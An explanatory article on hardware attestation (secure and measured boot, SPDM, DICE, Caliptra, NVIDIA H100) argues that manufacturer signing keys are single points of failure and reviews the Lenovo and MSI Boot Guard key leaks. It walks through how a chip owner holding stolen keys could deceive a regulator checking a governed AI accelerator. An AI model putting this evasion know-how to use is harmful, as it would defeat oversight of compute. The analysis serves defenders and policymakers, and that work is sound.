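# Manufacturer signing keys as a single point of failure in hardware attestation

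## How a chip proves its identity and its firmware

Hardware attestation lets a chip give someone elsewhere checkable evidence of which chip it is and which firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. The device signs a statement of both facts, called an attestation, and a party or service called the verifier checks it and decides whether to trust the device. Data centres need this because a cloud server contains processors, network cards, drives and accelerators from many suppliers, and the company that runs it cannot tell by looking whether a network card still holds the firmware its manufacturer installed. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from an industry group for data-centre hardware, opens with that problem.

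The signatures in an attestation lead back to a few private keys that the chip's manufacturer holds. A verifier who has never handled the chip trusts it because they trust those keys.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates, HSMs and fuses

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who has the hash of a firmware file can therefore use it to check whether a copy of the file matches the original. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets the minimum strength at SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit (48-byte) hash. A measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration that the chip records during start-up.

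A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. The check doesn't show who used the key, so signatures made with a stolen copy also pass.

A public key does not by itself identify its owner, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that the key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The CA may itself hold a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root CA, whose public key the verifier already has and accepts without further proof. The verifier checks every signature in this certificate chain. Anyone who controls a CA's private key can issue a certificate for any key, including one that never belonged to a real chip.

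Manufacturers keep such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that hold a private key and sign with it without releasing it. The Open Compute Project assigns HSMs to both the firmware-signing key and the provisioning CA key, which the manufacturer uses to certify each new chip's identity key. An HSM makes a key hard to copy but does not restrict what an authorised operator can sign with it, which is presumably why the project also calls for audits of all firmware signed and of the number of certificates issued.

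The Open Compute Project recommends that the keys anchored in the chip sign only a list of other keys, and that the keys on this list sign the firmware. The anchored keys are then rarely needed and can stay in an offline HSM, while the everyday firmware-signing keys sit in HSMs that the manufacturer's build systems can reach.

The anchor is a set of fuses, which are one-time programmable bits in the chip that nobody can reset. In the factory, the manufacturer typically programs them with a secret unique to the chip and a hash of the public key (or list of public keys) whose signatures the chip will accept on firmware. A hash is enough because the firmware file includes the full public key, which the chip hashes and compares with the stored hash. Attackers who control the software cannot rewrite the fuses to install their own key. The manufacturer cannot rewrite them either, so replacing a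 compromised key depends on spare keys and fuses that it planned in advance.

Fixed boot code, fuses and the device secret form the root of trust, the part of the chip that must work correctly for the rest to be trusted.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot prevents a chip from running firmware without a valid signature. In the Open Compute Project's basic flow, the fixed boot code copies the public key and the first piece of firmware into internal memory, where nobody can swap them after the check. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the firmware's signature before running it. That first piece can then verify the next, and so on. If a check fails, the device enters a recovery procedure, which must also require valid signatures.

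During measured boot, the code already running on the chip hashes each new piece of code before it starts and stores the hash as a measurement. This records what the chip runs but doesn't block any of it. The chip later reports the measurements in an attestation, and the verifier compares them with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved firmware.

A device can pass secure boot and still fail attestation. Suppose a manufacturer signed a firmware version two years ago and researchers have since found a serious vulnerability in it. The signature is still valid, so the chip runs the old version unless someone has raised the minimum version number in its fuses. But the verifier receives the hash of a version it no longer approves and rejects the device. The same happens to a chip that runs good firmware with its debugging port open, if the chip measures that setting too.

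The opposite case, in which a chip rejects firmware whose hash matches the reference value, is rarer. It can happen when the manufacturer has withdrawn the key that signed the firmware. A device with only measured boot would run the same firmware, report its hash and pass verification.

Secure boot therefore makes its decision on the device, without a network, by a rule that is hard to change. Measured boot leaves the decision to a remote party, who can quickly change the list of approved firmware. Secure boot depends on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, while attestation depends on the manufacturer's provisioning CA key behind the chip's identity.

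### One attestation, step by step

The exchange usually uses SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model. DMTF, a not-for-profit association of hardware and software companies, publishes the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made the family of SPDM documents an international standard. Equipment in the field lags behind the newest version. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 for collecting measurements from its network devices, although DMTF's May 2025 version was already 1.4.

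A complete attestation over SPDM goes roughly as follows.

1. The verifier and the device agree on a protocol version, on the functions that the device supports and on the cryptographic algorithms.
2. The verifier asks for the device's certificate chain. It may ask for hashes of the certificates first, and skip the transfer if it has checked the same chain before.
3. The verifier checks every signature in the chain, from the device's own certificate up to a root CA that it already trusts.
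4. The verifier draws a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it with a request for measurements.
5. The device signs the nonce and the measurements together, using the private key that belongs to the last certificate in its chain, and returns the result.
6. The verifier checks this signature with the public key in that certificate.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values and decides whether to admit the device, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

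The nonce prevents replay. Without it, someone could record an accurate answer on Monday, load different firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's answer again. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a guide for the company's data processing units (network cards with their own processors), uses a random 32-byte nonce, which makes a chance repeat practically impossible. In the interface of OpenBMC, open-source firmware for the small controllers that manage servers, one signature covers both the nonce and the measurements. If it covered only the nonce, someone could attach old measurements to a new answer.

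Signing the nonce also stops a simpler fraud, in which a counterfeit device presents a genuine device's certificate chain, which is public. The counterfeit fails at step 6 because it lacks the genuine device's private key. The SPDM specification makes the signed challenge optional, but the Open Compute Project requires it for devices that follow its rules.

Step 7 needs reference values, which the manufacturer often supplies. NVIDIA publishes them in a file that omits values that differ between units, such as serial numbers, so one file works for every unit of a product. When a verifier relies on such a file, the manufacturer certifies the chip, signs the firmware and also defines which measurements count as good.

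### How DICE ties a key to the firmware

If one permanent key signed every attestation and the running firmware could use it freely, malicious firmware could claim the hash of the approved version. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) prevents this by making the signing key depend on the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, the standards body that maintains DICE, released a draft of version 1.3 of its *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) for public review in July 2026.

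Caliptra 2.0, a small security block that chip designers build into a larger chip, is a good example because its design is open. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware consortium, publishes the specification, circuit design and code. At every cold start, Caliptra computes a series of secrets, using a one-way function to derive each new secret from the previous one and some further data. Each new secret yields a key pair, and the key from each step signs a certificate for the key from the next.

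| Key pair | Secret from which it comes | Signer of its certificate | What the certificate tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | s₁ = f(device secret, fixed label) | The manufacturer's provisioning CA | This is a genuine chip, and which one |
| LDevID | s₂ = f(s₁, random bits from the owner) | IDevID key | The chip as its owner set it up |
| AliasFMC | s₃ = f(s₂, hash of the first firmware stage and security settings) | LDevID key | Which first stage runs, and whether the debugging port is open |
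| AliasRT | s₄ = f(s₃, hash of the next firmware stage) | AliasFMC key | Which main firmware runs inside Caliptra |
| Leaf key | s₄ and the other measurements that Caliptra holds | AliasRT key | What else the chip has loaded; this key signs the nonce |

The device secret starts as 512 random bits, stored in scrambled form in fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification describes how version 2.1 of the design and its fixed boot code handle the secret. The hardware unscrambles it into a protected store, and the boot code derives s₁ from it and then erases the secret. The boot code also erases the private IDevID key after using it to sign the LDevID certificate. When any replaceable firmware starts, the secrets below its own level have already been erased.

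The scheme relies on two properties of *f*. Changing a single bit in the first firmware stage changes s₃ and every later key in the ladder. *f* is also one-way, so code that knows s₄ cannot compute s₃. The first stage hashes the next stage, writes the hash into the AliasRT certificate, and signs the certificate with the AliasFMC key, which it then withholds from the next stage. Malicious code in the next stage can sign anything with its own key, but the certificate for that key already contains the code's true hash.

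The IDevID certificate links the chip to its manufacturer. During production, the chip derives its IDevID key pair and sends the public key in a certificate request, and the provisioning CA, an HSM connected to the production line, signs the certificate. This happens only once, as CHIPS Alliance describes the certificate as non-renewable and sets its expiry date at 31 December 9999. The CA also has to trust the production line. The Open Compute Project points out that a new chip has no root of trust yet for the CA to rely on, so the two cannot exchange a challenge and response, and provisioning has to take place in a trusted facility with a secure channel to the chip.

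The LDevID level protects against a thief in the supply chain who read the device secret before delivery and could therefore compute the IDevID key and impersonate the chip permanently. After the chip arrives, the owner can program up to 256 more random bits into fuses. Caliptra mixes these bits into s₂, so the thief cannot derive the resulting LDevID key. The owner must register that key immediately and then stop accepting IDevID signatures as proof of any other LDevID key. Because the thief can also sign with the IDevID key, the owner needs separate evidence that the first registration is genuine.

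### What Caliptra checks, and what a verifier can learn from it

Caliptra combines the ladder with secure boot. Before the boot code derives s₃, it hashes the manufacturer's list of public keys and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. It checks that the fuses don't mark the chosen key as revoked, then verifies the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on the firmware. The signatures cover only a short header, which contains the hash of a table of contents. The table contains the hashes of the two firmware stages, so the signatures indirectly authenticate every byte of both. Finally, the boot code rejects firmware whose version number is below the minimum in the fuses.

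CHIPS Alliance gives an example of how much a verifier can learn from an attestation. Suppose that firmware versions A and C are sound and version B has a known flaw. Caliptra can change firmware without a restart, so a chip now running C may have started on A and then run B, which may have done damage before C replaced it. The verifier therefore needs to determine whether B has run at any time since the chip powered on.

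The chip records the firmware versions it loads in a cumulative register. Before a new version starts, the first firmware stage replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ m), the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement m. Software can add to the register in this way but cannot restore an earlier value. The device also keeps an unprotected list of the versions it loaded. The verifier sends a nonce, receives the certificates, the register value and the list, and recomputes the register from the list. If someone has deleted version B from the list, the result does not match the value the device sent. While it ran, B could have tampered with other measurements in working memory, but it could not remove its own trace from the register or alter how A and C report it. If B is still running, the AliasRT certificate contains its hash, and the verifier rejects the device at once.

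So the scheme handles faulty firmware well. But its evidence starts with a certificate signed outside the chip, normally by the manufacturer. If that certificate is for a key that no genuine chip ever held, the rest of the chain can be fully consistent and still describe a device that does not exist.

Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the 2.0 specification. It is intended for data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives, and version 2.0 adds parts such as memory modules and power supplies. The commitments to use it are narrower. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the cloud chips they design themselves, and AMD in its server chips.

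Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre of a chip. It always verifies and measures its own firmware, but its role in the rest of the chip depends on the mode. In passive mode, the chip's other firmware checks its own later stages and stores their measurements in Caliptra before running them, so an attestation about those stages is only as reliable as the firmware that supplied the measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and also authorises the remaining firmware. The threat model for both modes excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the circuits inside.

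### Governed chips and the single point of failure

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in functions that let an outside party verify or restrict its location or use. That party might be a government agency checking whether the chip is still in the country to which its manufacturer sold it, or a regulator enforcing a limit on its use. These functions depend on attestation, because a location report has little value unless the verifier knows which chip sent it and which firmware produced it. A cloud company attesting its own machines wants true answers, but the owner of a governed chip may want the verifier to receive false ones, and has physical access to the chip. The Open Compute Project wants customers' keys to replace the manufacturer's entirely, or else to come first where a device requires both signatures. A governed chip could not allow full replacement, because its owner could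 then sign firmware that omits the restriction.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone defeats the whole system. In hardware attestation, that part is a manufacturer's private key. Someone who extracts one chip's secret can impersonate only that chip, but someone who can use the provisioning CA key can create identities that every verifier relying on that CA will accept. Similarly, someone who can use the firmware-signing key can sign firmware that will be accepted by every chip whose fuses point to that key. Neither key has to be stolen for this to happen, because a manufacturer that signs under a government's order produces equally valid signatures without the key leaving its HSM.

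Some verifiers can rely on a certificate from the chip's owner instead of the manufacturer's. A company that buys chips can register their keys on arrival and issue its own certificates, and CHIPS Alliance provides for verifiers that prefer these. This does not help much with a governed chip, because the owner's honesty is in question. An outside verifier who cannot rely on the owner's certificate has only the manufacturer's.

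## What each manufacturer key can be used for once it escapes

The manufacturer of an AI chip holds at least five kinds of key on which attestation can depend: the firmware-signing key, the provisioning CA key, a key that signs reference values, a key that signs the verdicts of the manufacturer's online verification service, and a key or secret that authorises debug access. A thief can use the firmware-signing key or the debug key to change what real chips do. The other three let a thief make verifiers accept false information about chips without changing the chips themselves.

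### Where the keys sit in NVIDIA's H100

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU used for AI, is an example of how these keys work together. It supports confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's code and data from the cloud company that runs the server. The customer uses attestation to confirm that the GPU is genuine before sending it anything. NVIDIA has published only part of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed more of it by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with patents, papers and talks.

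When a server starts the GPU, the driver (the host software that operates the GPU) gives it two firmware images, which NVIDIA usually ships with the driver. A security processor in the GPU checks the signature on the first image, and that image then checks the second. Anyone who controls the driver can choose which firmware to offer, and only the signature check stops them from running their own.

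The GPU's identity rests on a chain of five certificates. From the top, they belong to NVIDIA's root CA, the GPU model, the provisioning CA, the individual GPU and the key that signs its attestations. The GPU derives this last key from a fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware, much as in DICE. The driver supplies the top three certificates, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks NVIDIA's certificate status service for revoked certificates in the chain.

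An H100 attestation contains 64 measurement records. To check them, the verifier fetches two reference manifests, which are signed files of reference values. One covers the driver's firmware and the other covers the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA generates each manifest when it builds the driver or VBIOS, then signs and hosts it. The manifests have their own certificate chain and root certificate. For network devices, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement where a root CA for manifests certifies intermediate CAs for particular products.

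A customer can carry out these checks alone or send the attestation to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA write that the service fetches the manifests, checks the status of the certificates, compares the measurements and returns its verdict as a signed token. Customers check the token with a public key that NVIDIA publishes. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verdict also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled.

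### Keys that change what chips do

Every chip whose fuses point to a stolen firmware-signing key will run firmware the thief signs with it. The minimum version number in the fuses does not prevent this, because whoever signs the firmware also sets its version number.

To load the firmware, the thief needs administrator access to the server, control of an update channel or physical access to the chip. A stranger attacking a cloud company may find that hard to get, but the owner of a governed chip already has it. CHIPS Alliance allows a hash of the owner's public keys to be stored in Caliptra's fuses, and Caliptra then refuses any firmware that lacks the owner's signature. This second signature stops a thief who has only the manufacturer's key, but not an owner who has obtained that key or firmware signed with it.

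A manufacturer has no record of what other people sign with a copy of its key. Someone who collects attestations from many chips is more likely to notice the theft, because they may find a hash that doesn't match any release.

The debug key unlocks a chip's debug port, which engineers use to inspect and change what the chip is doing while it runs. Manufacturers lock the port before sale but may need to reopen it, for instance to find out why a returned unit failed, so the chip opens it for anyone who presents the right signature or secret token. Someone who steals a debug-signing key can unlock every chip that accepts it, while a token made for one unit unlocks only that unit. The thief normally also needs physical access to the chip or control of the hardware that manages the server.

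Caliptra limits what a thief gains by opening the port. It erases its secrets before the port opens, and the port can return to its locked state only after a full restart. If a chip starts with the port open, its attestation also shows this. The thief can therefore examine the chip but cannot make it attest as locked.

### Keys that change what verifiers believe

A thief with the provisioning CA key can certify a chip that exists only in software, without access to a real one. The program emulating the chip holds the certified key, so it can claim any firmware hash and sign any fresh nonce. The damage depends on how many verifiers accept certificates from that CA, and they may have no other CA to rely on. For example, in the separate root-of-trust chips of its network equipment, NVIDIA installs only certificates that chain to its own root, and it does not support others.

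The CA can also certify an impostor when no key has been stolen. CHIPS Alliance warns that in version 1.0 of Caliptra, someone between the chip and the HSM could replace the chip's certificate request with their own. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests.

An invented chip needs a serial number, which gives the manufacturer and the verifier a chance to catch it. The manufacturer can check the number against its production records. A verifier who registered every chip on arrival can see that a number is new, or that a known number now appears with a different key. A certificate status service helps only if it has a record of which certificates the CA itself issued. NVIDIA's service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", but a service that keeps only a list of revoked certificates could return "good" for a certificate the manufacturer never issued.

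*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of an Intel processor and an H100 in Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter an attestation and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A thief who gained the same ability could impersonate real processors with valid serial numbers, whereas a physical attack such as TEE.fail yields the keys of the machine under attack.

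A thief who has the key that signs reference values can sign a false manifest that makes a verifier treat any hash as approved. The thief must also get that manifest to the verifier, for example by breaking into the service that distributes manifests. The chip still requires a valid signature on its firmware, so the key by itself is mainly useful for bringing back old firmware that the manufacturer signed and later withdrew because of a flaw.

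Outsiders have some chance of detecting a false manifest. Anyone can ask NVIDIA's manifest service for a list of the manifests it holds, according to the wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body. An entry for a driver version that NVIDIA never released would stand out. But if the thief replaced the contents of an existing manifest, only someone who had kept the original could tell. A false manifest sent directly to one verifier would not appear on the list.

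A thief who has the online verification service's key can sign a favourable verdict about any device, even one that doesn't exist, without needing a chip or a certificate. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents verification by NVIDIA's online service as the safest option. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud server that can prove what code it runs. This should make the service harder to tamper with, but a customer who receives only a token cannot tell whether the service or a thief signed it.

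The key also affects more than NVIDIA's direct customers, because Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, relies on NVIDIA's service to check NVIDIA GPUs. CENSUS advises customers of Intel's service to compare each token with the original attestation, since otherwise they are trusting the service rather than the hardware. Another reason for the comparison is that CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests.

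| Key | What it normally signs | What a thief gains | Reach | Further access needed | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Firmware releases | Rogue firmware that chips will run | Every chip whose fuses point to the key | Administrator or physical access, or an update channel | A verifier with exact hashes |
| Debug key | Permission to open a chip's debug port | Control over a running chip | Every chip that accepts the key, one at a time | Usually physical access or control of management hardware | A verifier who checks the debug status |
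| Provisioning CA key | One identity certificate per new chip | Chips that exist only in software | Every verifier that accepts the CA | None to any chip | The manufacturer, from production records; a verifier who registered the real chips |
| Reference-value key | Manifests of approved hashes | Approval for any hash | Every verifier that uses the manifests | A way to deliver the false manifest | Anyone who compares manifests with known releases |
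| Verification service's key | Verdicts on attestations | A favourable verdict on any device | Every customer who relies on the tokens | A way to deliver the false token | A customer who rechecks the original attestation; the service, from its logs |

### Rogue firmware is still measured

An attacker with a stolen firmware-signing key can get rogue firmware past secure boot, but not necessarily past attestation. DICE ties a chip's attestation key to the hash of its firmware, regardless of who signed it. Rogue firmware therefore gets a different attestation key and a certificate containing its own hash, so a verifier that accepts only an exact list of approved hashes rejects it.

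The same holds for other AI chips built on DICE. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for Graphcore's accelerators in which every derived key changes with the firmware and only the card's permanent identity stays the same. Rogue firmware therefore can't access the approved version's secrets either.

Checking firmware against an exact list of approved hashes defeats a thief who has the firmware-signing key, but not one who has the provisioning CA key. Someone with the CA key writes the firmware hash into the fake chip's certificates, so they can copy an approved hash from the list.

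The defence against rogue firmware has five exceptions.

If a verifier accepts anything the manufacturer signed, it will also accept anything a thief signs with the stolen key. The rule is convenient because nobody has to update a list after each release. Intel's SGX, a technology for protecting individual programs, supports it directly. CENSUS explains that an SGX attestation identifies the key that signed the program, and a verifier can base its rule on that key.

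The exact list can also come from the compromised party. NVIDIA keeps separate certificate chains for its GPUs and its manifests, but it generates the manifests during firmware builds, so an intruder in the build system might obtain rogue firmware with a matching manifest. A verifier can avoid this dependence by compiling the firmware from source and hashing the result. CENSUS did so for the Intel program that signs attestations, and its hash matched Intel's. It found no public way to reproduce the build of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the rest of the server, so outsiders have to accept the hash that Intel or the cloud company gives them.

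The argument also assumes that, during start-up, fixed code takes the first measurement and replaceable firmware never has access to the permanent identity key. Caliptra meets both conditions, but in Graphcore's design a replaceable bootloader derives the card's permanent identity key. Rogue firmware at that level would therefore have access to a key that does not change with the firmware, and might be able to make false measurements appear genuine.

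If debug access is open, someone with access to the debug port could change the firmware in memory after the chip has started an approved version and measured it correctly. The recorded hash would still match the approved version, but not the firmware now running. NVIDIA's verdict lists the debug status separately from the result of the measurement comparison, so a customer who reads only the comparison could miss the problem.

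Finally, measurement achieves nothing if nobody asks the device to attest. Home computers normally aren't asked to, including those put at risk when firmware-signing keys leaked from the PC maker MSI in 2023.

### What outsiders cannot check on the H100

It is hard to say whether the argument holds for the H100 because too little of its design is public. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers and verification tools, but most of the confidential-computing components remain closed. Gu and colleagues found two accounts of which part of the GPU produces attestations. According to a conference talk, it is the security processor that starts first, but according to NVIDIA's patents, it is another processor called SEC2. They also concluded from the patents that only SEC2 can read the GPU's permanent identity key, but they could not determine exactly how SEC2 starts.

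Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable if NVIDIA's firmware is trustworthy, as their threat model assumes. But if the firmware-signing key is stolen, the firmware inside the trusted part may be the attacker's. An outsider then needs to know whether replaceable firmware can ever use the identity key, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

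Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host and found that 1,042 register fields still returned values with confidential computing switched on. NVIDIA has not documented what each of these fields does.

CENSUS notes that the H100's attestation covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, which could interfere with the encrypted connection to the GPU. The customer has to check the driver through the processor's attestation, which depends on keys held by Intel or AMD. Assurance about the whole machine therefore depends on the keys of two manufacturers, and the failure of either can be enough to deceive the customer.

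### One accelerator under five compromises

Suppose a regulator requires accelerator number 1001 to run firmware version 7, which reports the chip's location. The regulator has stopped accepting version 5 because of a flaw that lets the owner falsify the report. The owner wants to secretly move the chip abroad and has obtained one of the manufacturer's keys. The regulator sends a nonce and expects an attestation with the hash of version 7.

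- With the firmware-signing key, the owner loads rogue firmware that reports the old location. The chip runs it, but the certificate contains the wrong hash and the regulator rejects the attestation. A regulator who accepted any firmware with the manufacturer's signature would be deceived.
- With the provisioning CA key, the owner leaves a program behind that answers as accelerator 1001 running version 7. The regulator accepts the answer unless it recorded the real chip's identity key beforehand.
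- With the reference-value key, the owner goes back to version 5 and uses the flaw. A false manifest lists version 5 as approved. The plan works only if the manifest reaches the regulator and the chip's fuses still permit version 5.
- With the verification service's key, the owner sends the regulator a signed verdict that accelerator 1001 has passed. The regulator finds out only if it asks for the original attestation and checks it.
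- With the debug key, the owner starts version 7 and then changes the stored location through the debug port. A chip like Caliptra erases its secrets when the port opens and cannot answer the nonce. A chip that neither erases its secrets nor reports the open port gives an answer that the regulator accepts.

The result also depends on what the restriction does. If version 7 only reports a location, a false chip is enough to deceive the regulator. If it also stops the accelerator from working without regular permission, the provisioning CA key does not help, because the real chip still runs version 7 and needs that permission. The owner would instead need rogue firmware, control through the debug port, or the key that signs the permissions.

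An owner with both the firmware-signing key and the reference-value key can do much more than an owner with only one of them. The owner can run rogue firmware on the chip and include the firmware's hash in a false manifest, so the regulator's exact list no longer offers protection. The manufacturer can use all five keys without stealing any. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on functions built into AI chips.

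## Firmware-signing keys that leaked or were never secret

Since 2022, private keys that PC makers use to protect firmware have become public at least three times. Two leaks came from breaches or published source code, and in the third a company included the keys in its own software update. Other manufacturers sold products that relied on keys that had never been secret, either test keys or an example key from a published standard.

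Most of the cases involve Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first part of the firmware on PCs with Intel processors. The leaked Boot Guard keys were the ones PC makers control. They did not include Intel's own root key, on which Boot Guard also depends.

### How Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware

PC firmware, which many people still call the BIOS, follows a standard called UEFI. It is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, which an attacker with enough access can overwrite. Intel Boot Guard is meant to stop the PC from running altered firmware. Intel has published little about how Boot Guard works, but Binarly, a firmware-security company, has reconstructed much of the process. Its *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) describes roughly these steps.

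1. The processor loads microcode, the code that controls how it carries out instructions, and checks Intel's signature on it.
2. The processor loads a small program that Intel wrote and signed, called an Authenticated Code Module. The microcode contains a hash of the public key for checking this signature.
3. Intel's module reads a hash of the PC maker's public key from the fuses. It uses that key to check a signed file called the Key Manifest.
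4. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a second public key, which the module uses to check another signed file, the Boot Policy Manifest.
5. The Boot Policy Manifest contains the hash of the first block of firmware. The module hashes the block and compares the two values.
6. The first block starts and checks the rest of the firmware by a method that the PC maker chose.

Intel's *Firmware Interface Table BIOS Specification* confirms that the processor runs Intel's module before the first instruction of the PC maker's firmware.

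Steps 1 and 2 depend on Intel's keys, and steps 3 to 5 depend on the PC maker's. A thief who has the PC maker's keys cannot change Intel's module, but can give it false manifests and a false first block that pass its checks. This works only on PCs whose fuses contain the hash of the stolen key. If Intel's own key leaked, a thief could replace the checking module itself on PCs from every maker.

Two manifests can limit the damage from a leak. A PC maker can use one Key Manifest key for a whole product series and a different Boot Policy key for each model. If a Boot Policy key leaks, the maker can issue an update whose Key Manifest points to a new key. An update cannot fix a leaked Key Manifest key, because that key's hash is permanently stored in fuses. Binarly found that Lenovo used the same key for both manifests in some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre computers, which removed this protection.

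### Whether the TPM would record rogue firmware

Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or a protected function that stores measurements and signs them for a verifier. Its registers are cumulative, like the one in Caliptra. Whether the TPM's measurements reveal rogue firmware depends on which code measures the first block of firmware. If that block measures itself, a rogue version can record the hash of the approved one.

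Boot Guard can both block firmware and measure it (Slim Bootloader, *Boot Guard*). Intel (2024) describes it as a static root of trust for measurement, meaning the chain of measurements starts there when the PC is switched on, and says it is based partly on Intel's signed modules. *Intel Trusted Execution Technology*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, says that in a related Intel technology, Intel's module measures the first block into a TPM register called PCR0 before the processor starts running the firmware.

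Together, these documents indicate that Intel's module takes the first measurement. If so, a rogue first block could record false hashes for everything that started later, but its own true hash would remain in PCR0, where a verifier with the right reference value would detect it.

However, the PC maker has to enable this measurement. According to a developer's notes on GitHub, it requires Boot Guard profile 3 or 5, which is set in the fuses. Without it, the firmware may have to take the first measurement. coreboot's *Measured Boot* describes a design in which the first block measures itself before anything else, so a rogue block could produce a clean record.

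### Lenovo's keys, 2022

In September 2022, several private keys became public along with about 6 GB of firmware source code and tools for PCs with Intel's Alder Lake processors. The leak came from LCFC, which manufactures computers for Lenovo. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the leaked code combined Intel's reference code, firmware from the supplier Insyde and Lenovo's own additions.

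The leak included the keys for both manifests on four product lines, eight keys in all. Binarly concluded in November 2022 that Boot Guard was permanently compromised on any device that used them, but it found no such device. Lenovo's public firmware did not contain the keys, and a debug setting in the leaked files suggested that the keys were for development only.

In July 2023, Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* contradicted that assessment, reporting the same leaked keys on devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Binarly had never seen two manufacturers use the same Boot Guard key, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers.

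Intel gave a different explanation in a technical paper that Binarly (2023) quotes. It said that it supplies reference code with example keys, and that some manufacturers had used these keys in finished products instead of generating their own. Intel's *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, a post that accompanied the paper, states that, as far as Intel knows, none of its production signing keys has leaked. Intel keeps those keys in HSMs. The post describes all the Intel keys found in the leaks as test or pre-production keys that Intel had given manufacturers for firmware development.

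Intel's statement rules out the worst possibility, that the leaks let attackers sign Intel's own modules. But a PC with the hash of a test key in its fuses treats that key as genuine, so anyone with a copy of the key can sign firmware for that PC.

### The MSI breach, 2023

In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into the Taiwanese PC maker MSI. The group claimed to have taken 1.5 TB of data, including source code and private keys, and demanded $4 million. MSI confirmed the attack in a stock exchange filing, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. The group later said MSI had decided not to pay and began publishing the data.

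Binarly found two sets of keys in the leaked MSI data. One set signs firmware updates for 57 MSI products so that MSI's update tools accept them. The other set contains Boot Guard keys, and sources disagree on whether these affect 116 or 166 products.

The higher count of affected devices, 166, comes from Binarly. T0@st's *Money Message Ransomware Group Uploads Stolen MSI Data to Dark Web* quotes a post with that number by Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, and Binarly repeated it in July. But BleepingComputer reported 116 and noted that Binarly's published list had the same number of devices. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) and Computing also give 116. SC Magazine's *MSI breach-related Intel Boot Guard private key leak under investigation* gives 166 even though it summarizes BleepingComputer's article. BleepingComputer may have printed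 the higher number at first and corrected it from the list. The lower number is probably safer because it matches a list of named devices. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani wrote only "more than 100 MSI devices".

In a statement to ServeTheHome on 8 May 2023, Intel pointed out that system manufacturers generate these Boot Guard keys, which are not Intel signing keys (*Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023).

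An attacker who has only the Boot Guard keys still needs a way to write to the PC's flash memory, which usually requires physical access or a flaw in the firmware's write protection. On the 57 products for which both sets of keys leaked, Binarly concluded that administrator rights are enough, because the attacker can use the update keys to get rogue firmware past the update tools and the Boot Guard keys to get it past the check at start-up. The firmware then remains even if the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the hard drive, and most security software cannot detect it. Other researchers confirmed part of this by signing modified firmware with the leaked Boot Guard keys and installing it on an MSI device.

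The thieves had been inside MSI's network, so they could also have hidden code in MSI's own releases. Binarly compared all the firmware images on MSI's website with earlier versions and concluded that nobody had implanted malicious code. This is good evidence about the firmware MSI was distributing at the time, but it cannot rule out rogue firmware that someone signed elsewhere and installed on particular machines.

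MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website. That protects against a fake download, but not against an attacker who already has administrator rights. Richard Hughes, who develops firmware-update software for Linux, wrote on a GNOME blog that most modern MSI hardware now had basically no firmware security. His software already warned users about the leaked Lenovo keys, and he wanted to add MSI's. He had received no data from MSI, so he had to ask owners of MSI computers to send him the hashes in their fuses.

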